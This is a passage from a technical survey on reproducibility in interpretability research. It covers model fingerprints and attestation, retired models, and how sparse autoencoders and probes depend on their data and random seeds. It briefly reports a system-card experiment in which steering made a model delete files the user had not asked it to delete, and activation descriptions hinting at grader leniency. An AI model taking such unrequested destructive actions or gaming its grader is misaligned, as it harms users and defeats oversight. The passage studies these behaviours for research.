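| `gpt-4o` | 10.4% | 137 |
| `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` | 8.4% | 163 |
| `gpt-4.1` | 7.2% | 223 |

OpenAI documents the dated model names as fixed snapshots, and researchers widely cite them as such. Each dated name had fewer fingerprints than the undated name of the same model, but even the one with the fewest had 37, and each of those appeared in less than a fifth of the responses.

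`gpt-4o` and `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` had 121 fingerprints in common, which fits OpenAI's documentation that the undated name pointed to the August 2024 snapshot at the time, rather than to the newest of the three snapshots, from November 2024. `gpt-4.1` shared 156 fingerprints with its dated version. No other pair of names had any in common.

Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that the fingerprint cannot serve as a stable reference, and their data strongly support this. But the data do not show that the weights changed. According to OpenAI, the fingerprint also changes when the company updates the numerical settings of its servers, so a single set of weights running on 37 differently configured groups of machines could produce 37 fingerprints. In 2023 OpenAI expected such updates a few times a year, which is hard to reconcile with 223 values in two months. The servers may have become more varied,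 or the fingerprint may now cover more settings. OpenAI has not published a precise definition of the fingerprint.

The lack of overlap between different snapshots suggests that the fingerprint depends on the model as well as the machine. If so, a repeated fingerprint is some evidence that the weights have not changed, but a new one is very weak evidence that they have. The weights behind `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` may well have stayed the same for the whole two months, but nobody outside OpenAI can check. OpenAI has since deprecated the fingerprint field and left it out of its newer Responses interface, so outsiders are losing even this partial information.

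### Attestation and behavioural fingerprinting

Ristea and Mavroudis propose two ways to check whether a hosted system is still the one that was evaluated. The first, hardware attestation, needs the provider's cooperation. The provider runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that isolates the model from the rest of the machine. At the start, the provider commits to the weights and the serving configuration. The hardware then issues a report that ties a signing key to that configuration, and the system signs its answers with the key. Users can check the signature against the report to learn which configuration produced an answer, without seeing the weights.

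The user still has to trust the provider to set up the environment honestly. After that, the provider cannot alter the attested answers unnoticed unless it controls the whole attestation system. Attestation checks the configuration rather than the behaviour, so it catches even a provider that deliberately hides an update. The main obstacle is cost, since running large commercial models this way requires suitable hardware and a key-management system that the industry does not yet have.

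For interpretability, the report would need to list the weights' hash separately. If one hash covered the entire configuration, every update to the serving software would change it, and users could not tell whether the weights had changed too, as with OpenAI's fingerprints.

The second approach, behavioural fingerprinting, needs no cooperation. An outsider sends a set of test prompts, stores a compact summary of the answers, and repeats the test later. One such method, LLMmap, can tell 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy using eight queries. Detecting a change within one model is harder because the answers vary with the servers even when the model stays the same, and a useful test has to ignore that variation. The result is a probability, which becomes more reliable with more prompts.

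A provider that knows the prompts can tune an updated model to answer them as before. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest publishing some of the prompts, so that others can repeat the test, and keeping a changing set private. If answers to the public prompts stay the same while answers to the private prompts shift, the provider may have adapted to the test. They recommend fingerprinting for ordinary research, where the aim is to notice drift, and attestation for regulators, who may face a provider with a reason to hide changes.

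A behavioural fingerprint is useful to an interpretability researcher mainly as a warning. If the model's answers clearly change, the researcher has reason to doubt that an old finding about its internals still applies. The finding may no longer apply even if the answers stay the same, because reordering the model's neurons would not affect them.

Liu (2026), in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, proposes using a model's internal features to detect when a provider advertises a large model but quietly serves a cheaper one. While answering, the provider runs a public sparse autoencoder on one agreed layer and records the 32 most active features at each token position. It hashes these records into a single value, which it publishes with the answer. The user then picks random positions, and the provider reveals the records for them. The hash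 prevents the provider from changing the records after publishing it, and the user compares the revealed records with reference values from 96 test prompts.

The order matters because a provider that receives the question first can run the advertised model just for the test. In Liu's experiments on three open models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, the method rejected all 17 substitutes, including some that Liu had fine-tuned to imitate the advertised model's features. It added at most 2.1% to the running time when the server handled 32 requests together. Cryptographic proofs of the whole computation would give a firmer guarantee, but Liu estimates that they would take 1,000 to 10,000 times the normal running time.

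The proposal applies only where the provider is willing and a dictionary for the model is public, and companies seldom publish weights or dictionaries for their leading models. A provider could still serve a cheaper model and run the advertised one alongside it to produce the records. Liu answers that this would cost nearly as much as honest service, but the measurement comes from a single set-up. Liu also does not claim that the method would detect a fully retrained model.

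### Snapshots in system cards

Laboratories can read the activations of their own models, and some publish what they find in system cards, the long reports that accompany a release. Two of Anthropic's cards show how complicated it can be to identify which model was studied. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 both state that evaluations used the final snapshot unless the text says otherwise, and both say otherwise for their analyses of internals.

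| Card | Part of the work | Version, as Anthropic describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Training the sparse autoencoder | A snapshot from post-training |
| | Analyses of internals in general | "A variety of different early versions" |
| | Experiments on destructive actions | A previous version in which the problem was more pronounced |
| | Writing descriptions of activations | An earlier version, trained for this purpose |
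| Opus 5, July 2026 | Activations for the analysis of internals | An earlier training snapshot, not the released one |
| | Misalignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute | A pre-release checkpoint |

In experiments reported in the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic's researchers added vectors for emotions to the model's activations while it worked on coding tasks. Vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files that the user had not asked it to delete. Vectors for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect. The researchers reasonably chose a version that misbehaved more often, because they needed enough cases to study. But the experiment does not establish that the result holds for the model that Anthropic's partners use.

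Anthropic warns that the behaviours in these analyses may not fully represent the final model. The same caution applies to the features and vectors, since further training can change them too. Anthropic trained the dictionary on one snapshot but used its features to monitor transcripts sampled periodically during post-training, while the weights were still changing.

In its card for Opus 5, Anthropic reports using a tool that translates activations into short descriptions. In one expense-auditing task, the descriptions included "maybe the grader is lenient", although nobody had mentioned grading. Anthropic states in the paragraph introducing the method that the activations came from an earlier snapshot. This is good practice because a reader who turns straight to the striking example will find the warning close by.

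Anthropic probably used earlier snapshots because time was short. It made the first early version of Mythos Preview available to its staff on 24 February 2026 and published the card on 7 April. That left only six weeks to study the model's internals, and waiting for the final weights would have left even less. But repeating an analysis is much quicker than developing it, so Anthropic could rerun the same features and vectors on the released snapshot and report how far the results agree.

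It could also publish a hash of every snapshot it analyses. Outside readers cannot tell from the phrase "an earlier training snapshot" which version a claim is about. A hash would not reveal the weights, but an auditor who later gained access to them could use it to confirm that the files were the ones analysed.

External testing does not make up for the public's lack of access to a hosted model's activations. The UK AI Security Institute received a pre-release checkpoint of Opus 5 and compared it with the release checkpoints of four other models. The Institute could read the model's written reasoning, but the published results cover what the model did and wrote, not its activations.

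### Retired models

Claude 3 Sonnet, in which Anthropic's researchers found the Golden Gate Bridge feature in 2024, is no longer available on Anthropic's platforms. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company announced on 21 January 2025 that it would retire `claude-3-sonnet-20240229`, and did so on 21 July 2025. Requests to a retired model fail. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for models on their cloud services.

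Providers can retire models quickly by the standards of academic publishing. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 exactly one year after the date in its full name, 5 August 2025. The company promises customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, which is enough time to move an application to a new model but may not be enough to finish a study. Anthropic lists researchers' loss of access among the drawbacks of retiring models.

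In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of models it deploys for "significant internal use" from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It was only exploring making retired models available to the public again, and its deprecation page still describes this as a hope. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

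The promise seems to cover Claude 3 Sonnet, although that model had already been retired. It does not mention sparse autoencoders, and the Golden Gate Bridge feature is an entry in one particular autoencoder's dictionary. If Anthropic kept the weights but lost the dictionary, its researchers could train a new one and look for a similar feature, but they could not recheck the original. The promise also does not cover training snapshots unless the company used them widely. The early Mythos Preview that staff received in February probably qualifies, but a snapshot used only in an interpretability experiment may not.

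A finding about a model's internals stays true or false of the old weights whether or not anyone can run them, so Michaelov and colleagues' claim that research on retired models "expires" along with them is too strong for this kind of finding. Before Claude 3 Sonnet was retired in July 2025, outsiders could compare its answers with what the study would lead them to expect, but they could not test the feature directly because they never had access to the model's activations. Now only Anthropic, or someone it gives access to, could test the original finding. Outsiders can still look for similar features in open models, but that tests only the general idea.

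### Hosted models that write the labels

A study of a fully open model can still depend on a hosted one. A large dictionary has too many features for people to label by hand, so researchers often show a language model the texts on which a feature is most active and ask it for a short description. The label then depends on the version of that model, as well as on the texts and the instructions. One version might label a feature "deception" and another might label the same feature "sales tactics". A count of the features that concern deception could therefore change even if the features themselves did not.

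Anthropic's own analyses involve several such steps. For Opus 5, one network turned activations into descriptions, a Claude-based investigator checked them for mismatches with the model's stated reasoning, and Claude sorted the findings into themes before people reviewed them. Anthropic does not say which versions of Claude did the checking and sorting. It warns in the Mythos Preview card that its description-writing model can invent details, so it gives more weight to concepts that recur across token positions.

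Fixing the version would not make the labels fully repeatable. In its 2023 guide, OpenAI sent the same request to a GPT-3.5 model five times, with a fixed seed and a temperature of 0. All five responses had the same fingerprint but contained four different texts.

Model retirement also affects labelling scripts. One written for `claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022` has failed on Anthropic's platforms since that model retired on 28 October 2025. Anthropic recommends `claude-sonnet-5-5` as the replacement, but models from Claude 4.7 onwards reject requests that set a non-default temperature. The owner of a script that used a temperature of 0 to keep its labels consistent therefore has to change both the model and the sampling settings.

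Researchers can save a model's labels even when they cannot save the model. They should publish the labels with the example texts, the full instructions, the dated model name, the sampling settings and the date of the run. Readers can then check a label against its examples even after the labelling model is retired. An open-weight labeller pinned to a commit is easier to rerun, though it may write poorer labels. When researchers have to switch labelling models, they can have the old and new models label the same few hundred features while both are still available. If the two labels for a feature disagree, researchers can test both on new texts to see which better predicts when the feature becomes active.

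## Dataset versions behind a claim

A feature's label depends on both the example texts and the model that writes it, so a labelling record has to identify the dataset as well as the model. A claim also depends on data in three other ways, and a change in the data used for each could invalidate a different part of the claim.

| Role of the data | What a change can undo |
|---|---|
| Corpus that trained the model | Explanations of where a mechanism came from; assurances that the model had never seen the test prompts |
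| Data that fitted the probe or dictionary | The probe's direction, or the dictionary's set of features |
| Texts searched to label a neuron or feature | The label, though not the neuron or feature itself |
| Test set or prompt pairs | The score, and sometimes the concept that the claim is about |

The model's own training corpus matters least to most claims, because later changes to it don't change the finished weights. If EleutherAI corrected the text used to train Pythia, a circuit in the existing Pythia-1B would stay the same. But someone who had attributed the circuit to the amount of source code in the corpus might have to withdraw that explanation.

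### One neuron, several labels

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, the BERT study that Biderman and colleagues describe, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) kept the model fixed and changed only the texts they searched. They ran 624,712 sentences through BERT without fine-tuning it. The sentences came from four sources: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they took the final layer's vector at the marker token that opens the text and treated each of its 768 entries as a neuron. To find out what a neuron encoded, they read the ten sentences from one source that gave it the highest values.

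The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 asked what particular songs meant. The top sentences from the question-answering dataset described events and began with a date, and those from the novels described characters taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. A researcher with only the Quora data would probably have concluded that the neuron responds to song titles.

Neuron 221 was not unusual. Annotators looked for patterns in the top ten sentences of 25 randomly chosen neurons and 33 random directions, and in 29 random sets of sentences, without knowing which sets were random. Across the four sources, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. Each set had two annotators, and both found a pattern for 80% of the neurons, 82% of the random directions and 14% of the random sets. The figure for random directions is the most worrying, because there was no reason to expect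 those directions to mean anything.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations. The four sources occupy such separate regions that a linear classifier can usually identify a sentence's source from its vector. The top sentences from each source therefore lie in different regions, and sentences that lie close together tend to resemble each other whatever direction the researcher picked. Annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns. One found 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another found 40 patterns in 25 directions.

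Some meanings did hold across sources. The researchers sorted each source's sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from group to group. Within a single source, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed this pattern. Only 1.9% showed it in all four sources, but chance alone would produce almost none.

A neuron's label should therefore specify the texts it was based on. "Among Quora questions, neuron 221 is highest for questions about songs" is still true of that version of BERT, though the label was never true without the restriction to Quora questions.

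### Dictionaries depend on their training text

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, tested how much a sparse autoencoder's training text matters for finding the refusal direction. They trained two autoencoders on middle-layer activations of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. One used a filtered copy of the Pile, a large and varied text collection, and the other used LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Each autoencoder had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens, with the same training settings and the model's chat template around every text.

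The researchers then computed the refusal direction from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and tried to rebuild it from each dictionary's features. They needed more than 32 features from the Pile dictionary to do better than a single feature from the chat dictionary. This gap was hard to predict from general quality scores. On chat text, the chat dictionary explained 81% of the variance in the activations and the Pile dictionary explained 75%. On Pile text, the chat dictionary explained 74% and the Pile dictionary 81%.

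Kissane and colleagues labelled the features of both dictionaries using the same 4 million tokens of chat text, so the difference does not come from the text they searched. The chat dictionary's strongest feature for harmful prompts was active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. One of the Pile dictionary's strongest features for those prompts responded to line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The researchers also took the feature closest to the refusal direction in each dictionary and removed it from the model's activations. On 100 harmful instructions, removing the chat dictionary's feature suppressed refusals more than removing the Pile dictionary's, and slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself. They suspect that harmful requests are so rare in the Pile that a dictionary of this size does not learn a separate refusal feature.

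They also trained dictionaries on the base model, which had not yet been trained for chat. A base-model dictionary trained on chat data reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction more faithfully than a chat-model dictionary trained on the Pile. In this case, using the wrong text hurt the reconstruction more than using the wrong checkpoint.

The study covers one small model, with one dictionary for each combination of model and data. Some of the difference could come from the random seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports a case where dictionaries that differed only in their seed shared just 30% of their features. An informal study of GPT-2 small, *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, directly compares the effects of seed and dataset. It counts a feature as shared if the other dictionary has one pointing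 in nearly the same direction.

| What differed between two dictionaries of 12,288 features | Features shared |
|---|---|
| Random seed only | about 55% |
| The Pile or RedPajama, both broad collections | 29% |
| OpenWebText or RedPajama | 24% |
| RedPajama or TinyStories, a set of synthetic stories | 6% |

Several features could match the same partner, so all these percentages are probably too high. Their order is still informative. Changing the corpus altered the dictionary more than changing the seed did, and dictionaries trained on the most dissimilar corpora overlapped the least.

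The amount of training text also affects which features a dictionary learns. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. They paired features one to one and counted a pair as shared only if the cosine similarity was above 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) In one type of dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, the shared fraction rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction came close to the reference with far fewer tokens. In another type of dictionary, one loosely matched pair consisted of a small-data feature for medical words, particularly about cancer, and a reference feature for mathematical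 expressions and code. A dictionary trained on less text can evidently reconstruct activations well enough and still be a poor source for a claim about an individual feature.

Ghosh and colleagues also varied which activations they kept. A random sample preserved reconstruction better. Picking activations as far apart as possible favoured unusually long vectors, with a mean length 29% above normal in the smallest Gemma sample, but it gave features with better automatic descriptions in 79% of the matched comparisons. Describing a dictionary as "trained on 5 million tokens of FineWeb" (a large web corpus) would not show which selection method was used.

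Choosing text from the domain of interest often helps. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that dictionaries trained on medical text gave more specific and interpretable medical features than Gemma Scope, a public set of general dictionaries for Google's Gemma models. However, in tests on words with several meanings, *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) found higher precision (fewer false alarms) with text from the test's own domain, but higher recall (fewer misses) with general text.

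A researcher still needs data to choose the right feature from a finished dictionary. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) searched Gemma 2 dictionaries for features that indicate whether a question can be answered. Some features worked well across several datasets, but the standard search did not find them. If a chosen feature fails on new data, the dictionary may still contain a better one.

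### Probes learn from their examples

Probes can be just as sensitive to data, even though they have far fewer parameters. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful prompts from benign ones in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the training collections, but between 0% and 43% on harmful prompts from two other collections, HarmBench and AdvBench. A probe on Gemma-3-27B-it, trained on harmful prompts from ForbiddenQuestions and benign prompts from Alpaca, classified none of the HarmBench prompts as harmful.

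To test what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o make harmful prompts harmless while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified most of the harmless versions as harmful, and their accuracy fell to between 8% and 37%. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless prompts, accuracy returned to between 83% and 100%. With the model and probes unchanged, the new test data showed that the probes relied heavily on phrasing.

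This seems to conflict with Llorente-Saguer's finding that directions fitted partly on AdvBench reached an average AUC of 0.961 on HarmBench. The fitting data probably explain some of the difference. A probe trained to separate forbidden questions from Alpaca's instructions can succeed by detecting questions, but AdvBench, like Alpaca, consists mostly of instructions. The two studies also used different measures. AUC depends only on how the prompts are ranked, while accuracy depends on a fixed threshold. If every prompt in a new collection scores lower, all the harmful ones can fall below the old threshold while still scoring above the benign ones.

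Probes for truth also differ between datasets. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) fitted probes on seven datasets to predict whether a model's answer was correct. In Qwen 2.5 7B, most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and most probes transferred poorly. But the probes for the factual question sets TriviaQA and Natural Questions had a similarity above 0.7 and transferred well.

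Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, had more success with Llama 3.3 70B. A probe fitted to any one of five types of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked on the other four. It scored only about 0.55 AUC when the model changed its answer to agree with the user. But a probe fitted to all the domains together did well on each, so there was a common direction that probes fitted to narrower datasets had missed. Mixing datasets has limits, though, since Azizian and colleagues' probes still did much worse on a dataset left out of the mixture.

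Deception probes have the same weakness. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports that probes for Gemma 3 reach AUCs above 0.96 on clean benchmarks but are severely fragile on other kinds of data. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) partly remedies this by restricting the probe to a few directions along which activations vary when the model takes on different personas. Those probes carried over to new datasets better than probes fitted to the full activations.

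A new prompt set can also yield a different direction with the same effect. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) derived directions from several categories of refusal. The directions differed, but adding any of them to the activations made the model refuse more often, even when the prompt was benign. A claim about a direction's effect could therefore still hold after the prompts change, even if a claim about its exact coordinates does not.

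### When someone corrects the test set

Suppose a researcher tests a truth probe on six statements, where a higher score should mean "true". The original test set mislabels the statement about the boiling point of water.

| Statement | Probe's score | Original label | Corrected label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A triangle has three sides | 0.9 | true | true |
| Water boils at 100°C at sea level | 0.8 | false | true |
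| A square has five sides | 0.6 | false | false |
| Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor | 0.4 | true | true |
| The Sun orbits the Earth | 0.3 | false | false |
| Paris is in Spain | 0.2 | false | false |

With the original labels there are $2 \times 4 = 8$ pairs of a true and a false statement. The probe scores the true one higher in 6 of them, for an AUC of 0.75. With the corrected labels there are $3 \times 3 = 9$ pairs, of which it gets 8 right:

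$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{original}} = \tfrac{6}{8} = 0.75, \qquad \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{corrected}} = \tfrac{8}{9} \approx 0.89$$

The definition of "true" hasn't changed, so the researcher can recompute the AUC from the saved scores without running the model. If the correction had changed a statement's wording, the researcher would have to run the model on that statement again. If the mislabelled statement had been in the fitting data, the researcher would have to refit the probe, which would give a slightly different direction and therefore a new claim.

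Now suppose someone relabels the statements by whether the speaker is being honest with the user. Ying and colleagues built such a test by placing true and false statements after an instruction to play a dishonest person. They counted the true statements as lies because the user had asked for false ones. Applying that rule to the six saved scores reverses every label, and the AUC drops from 8/9 to 1/9. The probe still recognises true statements as well as before, but the test now measures a different concept. In a real test, the added instruction would also change the activations, so the AUC would not simply reverse. A researcher should report the new result as a separate claim and keep the earlier one.

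Many corrections fall between these cases. Azizian and colleagues used a language model to judge whether answers were correct. A better judge might fix plain mistakes, or it might start accepting answers that are only partly right. Comparing the changed labels with the written labelling rule usually shows which has happened. The researcher can recompute the score if the old labels broke the rule, but a change to the rule also changes the concept.

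### Pinning the data

Hugging Face stores datasets in Git repositories, as it does models, so commit hashes and file hashes identify dataset versions the same way. For a small test set, it is safest to publish the prompts and labels themselves.

A list of row identifiers for each split records which rows a study used, which a commit alone does not. "A random 20% for testing" can mean different rows if the seed, the row order or the splitting code changes. If the dataset has no identifiers, a hash of each row's text can replace them and also reveal exact duplicates that appear in both the fitting data and the test set.

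The data used is harder to identify when the corpus is large, because a training program often streams the corpus and stops after a set number of tokens. Ghosh and colleagues used 500 million of FineWeb's trillions of tokens. To shuffle a stream, a program typically fills a buffer with documents, draws one at random and replaces it with the next document from the files. The sample therefore depends on the file order, the buffer size and the seed, as well as on the dataset's commit.

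The program then alters the data before they reach the autoencoder. For Gemma-2-2B, Ghosh and colleagues split the text into 1,024-token sequences, discarded the activation at the beginning-of-sequence token, and removed activations whose norm was more than ten times a reference value. Training libraries save some of these settings with the dictionary, but a researcher should check that the filters and the selection method are among them.

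The record should also include the chat template. Kissane and colleagues formatted every passage of the Pile as a user instruction. Someone who later runs their dictionary on Pile text without the template is using the same corpus but different inputs, and this mismatch is serious when the features of interest respond to the template's own tokens.

One hash can cover most of the details that identify a dataset version. After tokenizing and wrapping the text, the program hashes the token numbers in the order the model receives them. At four bytes per token, 500 million tokens take up 2 GB, which a computer can hash in seconds. Any change in the documents, their order, the tokenizer or the template changes the hash. The hash does not cover filters that the program later applies to the activations, and nobody can recover the text from it, so the commit, seed and settings are still necessary.

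### The Pile and its filtered copy

EleutherAI assembled the Pile in 2020 and trained Pythia on it. Its first host reportedly no longer offers the original, after copyright complaints about a collection of books in it. Many researchers now use a filtered copy called "The Pile (uncopyrighted)", which is easy to confuse with the original.

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, name the filtered copy of the Pile as their training text but cite the 2020 paper, which describes the original. They write only "the Pile" when summarising Kissane and colleagues' study, which also used the filtered copy. The GPT-2 study of feature matching lists the filtered copy among its settings but refers only to the Pile in its results. It also omits a comparison between OpenWebText and the Pile on the grounds that the Pile contains OpenWebText. That may not be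 true of the filtered copy, depending on what the filter removed.

A dictionary trained on the original Pile still works if its file survives, but nobody can retrain it on the same data with only the filtered copy. A feature whose strongest examples came from the missing books may get a different label when the filtered copy is used. A count from that copy of how often Pythia saw a passage in training could be too low, or even zero.

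A researcher can use a private copy of the original if its hashes match hashes recorded before the withdrawal. Otherwise, a researcher who retrains on the filtered copy should describe the result as a replication on different data. If the new dictionary lacks a feature that the old one had, possible causes include the missing text and a different random seed.

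## How much findings vary when the model has not changed

A sparse autoencoder's features can change when only the random seed changes, so a comparison of two checkpoints needs a baseline from a single checkpoint. Suppose a researcher trains one autoencoder on a base model and another on its fine-tuned version, and finds that 60% of the first one's features have no counterpart in the second. That result is no evidence that fine-tuning changed anything if 60% also have no counterpart when the researcher trains both autoencoders on the base model with different seeds.

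The researcher needs a baseline, which is how much the results differ when someone runs the same analysis twice on the same weights. For the simplest probes, which take the difference between two average activations, the baseline is practically zero because the same prompts give the same result every time. Baselines can be large for dictionaries, because their training starts from random weights, and for circuits, because they depend on a sample of prompts and many settings.

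### Matching features between two dictionaries

Feature numbers are arbitrary, so comparing two dictionaries starts with pairing up their features. Paulo and Belrose use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They run it once on the encoder directions, which determine when each feature is active, and once on the decoder directions, which determine what it adds to the reconstruction. A feature counts as shared if it gets the same partner both times and both similarities reach 0.7, the threshold Ghosh and colleagues also used.

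A small example shows what the one-to-one rule does. Let the similarities between two features of dictionary A and two of dictionary B be:

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| $a_2$ | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Pairing $a_1$ with $b_1$ and $a_2$ with $b_2$ gives a total of 1.2, and the other pairing gives 0.9. The algorithm chooses the first, so only $a_1$ has a partner above 0.7. If each feature were matched to its nearest neighbour instead, $a_1$ and $a_2$ would both match $b_1$ and count as shared. In real dictionaries, the two rules give nearly the same answer.

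Paulo and Belrose trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. They used different random seeds but the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and the dictionaries shared only 42% of their features. After they trained seven more with other seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight. The overlap was smaller for larger dictionaries and for those with more active features per token, and it increased with longer training.

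Features without a partner can still be meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well where it would be active (a score of 0.865 out of 1). The algorithm had paired it with a feature in the other dictionary that responded to characters inside longer words. The model may therefore still represent something even if a new dictionary has no feature for it.

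### Features that rarely come back

With only two dictionaries, a researcher can't tell a feature that returns in half of all runs from one that never returns. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights. For each feature $i$ in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. Dividing that count $X_i$ by 95 estimates the feature's chance of reappearing:

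$$\hat p_i = \frac{X_i}{95}$$

Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if $\hat p_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. In their main experiment, 52.2% of features were stable, 9.8% were unstable, and the other 38% were in between. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the two studies used different models and layers, and Gerasimov and colleagues used smaller dictionaries and did not require the encoder directions to match.

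The type of dictionary also makes a large difference. A TopK dictionary keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each token, a ReLU dictionary is trained with a penalty on feature activity, and a JumpReLU dictionary learns a threshold for each feature.

| Type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
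| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The last two dictionaries reconstruct activations equally well, but the TopK one has three times as many unstable features. A researcher therefore can't reuse a baseline from a paper that used another type of dictionary, or even the same type with a different number of active features.

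More training reduced the unstable share in the main setting at first, but the share then levelled off at around 8%, even with 10 billion training tokens. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a dictionary trained on a random fraction of the activations will approach the one trained on all of them as the data grow. The proof assumes, among other things, that training finds the best possible dictionary and that only one set of features is best, ignoring their order. The plateau suggests that at least one of these assumptions fails for real dictionaries.

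Unstable features are usually less important. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, and stable ones on 0.44%. To make up for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, but removing the unstable ones still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of the descriptions of stable ones. A claim about a rarely active feature that detects word fragments therefore deserves extra suspicion.

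A feature can have a convincing description without being stable or reflecting anything the model learned. The researchers also trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Hardly any of the features were stable, but automatic descriptions of them could still get high scores.

### When the subspace is stable and the features are not

Some unstable features may be different ways of dividing up the same part of activation space. For example, one dictionary might have three features in a plane, pointing at 0°, 120° and 240°, while another has three in the same plane at 60°, 180° and 300°. Either set can build any vector in the plane, even though feature activations can't be negative. But each feature is 60° from its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so the two dictionaries share no features at the usual threshold.

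Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions and 20 lay in one plane. Dictionaries trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, while the features in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one dictionary's unstable features also accounted well for the unstable features of the others.

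The claim "activity in this subspace distinguishes these prompts" may therefore survive retraining even when "feature 4,117 detects these prompts" does not. But the shared region in GPT-2 had an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, or 59% to 65% of the full activation space, so knowing that a feature lies within it narrows down the feature's location very little. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature arises in this way.

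### Agreement that comes from the starting weights

Two dictionaries that start from the same weights can also look misleadingly similar, partly because their features may not have moved far from those weights. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared a JumpReLU dictionary's decoder directions with their random starting values. After 5% and even 10% of training, most directions still had a cosine similarity close to 1 with their starting values, although reconstruction had already stopped improving much.

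Sharing a random seed may have raised the overlap reported in some published comparisons. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every dictionary in Gemma Scope used the same seed, which may partly explain why one study was able to match features between neighbouring layers. Ghosh and colleagues give three examples of matched features from their 5-million-token and 500-million-token dictionaries, and in two of them the feature has the same number in both (2782 and 1507). With many thousands of features, that would be very unlikely unless the dictionaries had the same starting weights. If they did, separate seeds would probably have given lower overlaps than the study reports.

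Average similarity also needs a random baseline, because even unrelated dictionaries score above zero. In 768 dimensions, the closest of 16,384 random directions to any given direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.14. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* describes dictionaries trained on a limited budget whose similarity across seeds was within 1.5% of the random baseline, even though their reconstruction seemed to have converged. Bright Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, also found that similarity lagged behind reconstruction in a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, but similarity across seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 passes, reaching 0.73, or 2.44 times the random baseline.

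### The null-step control

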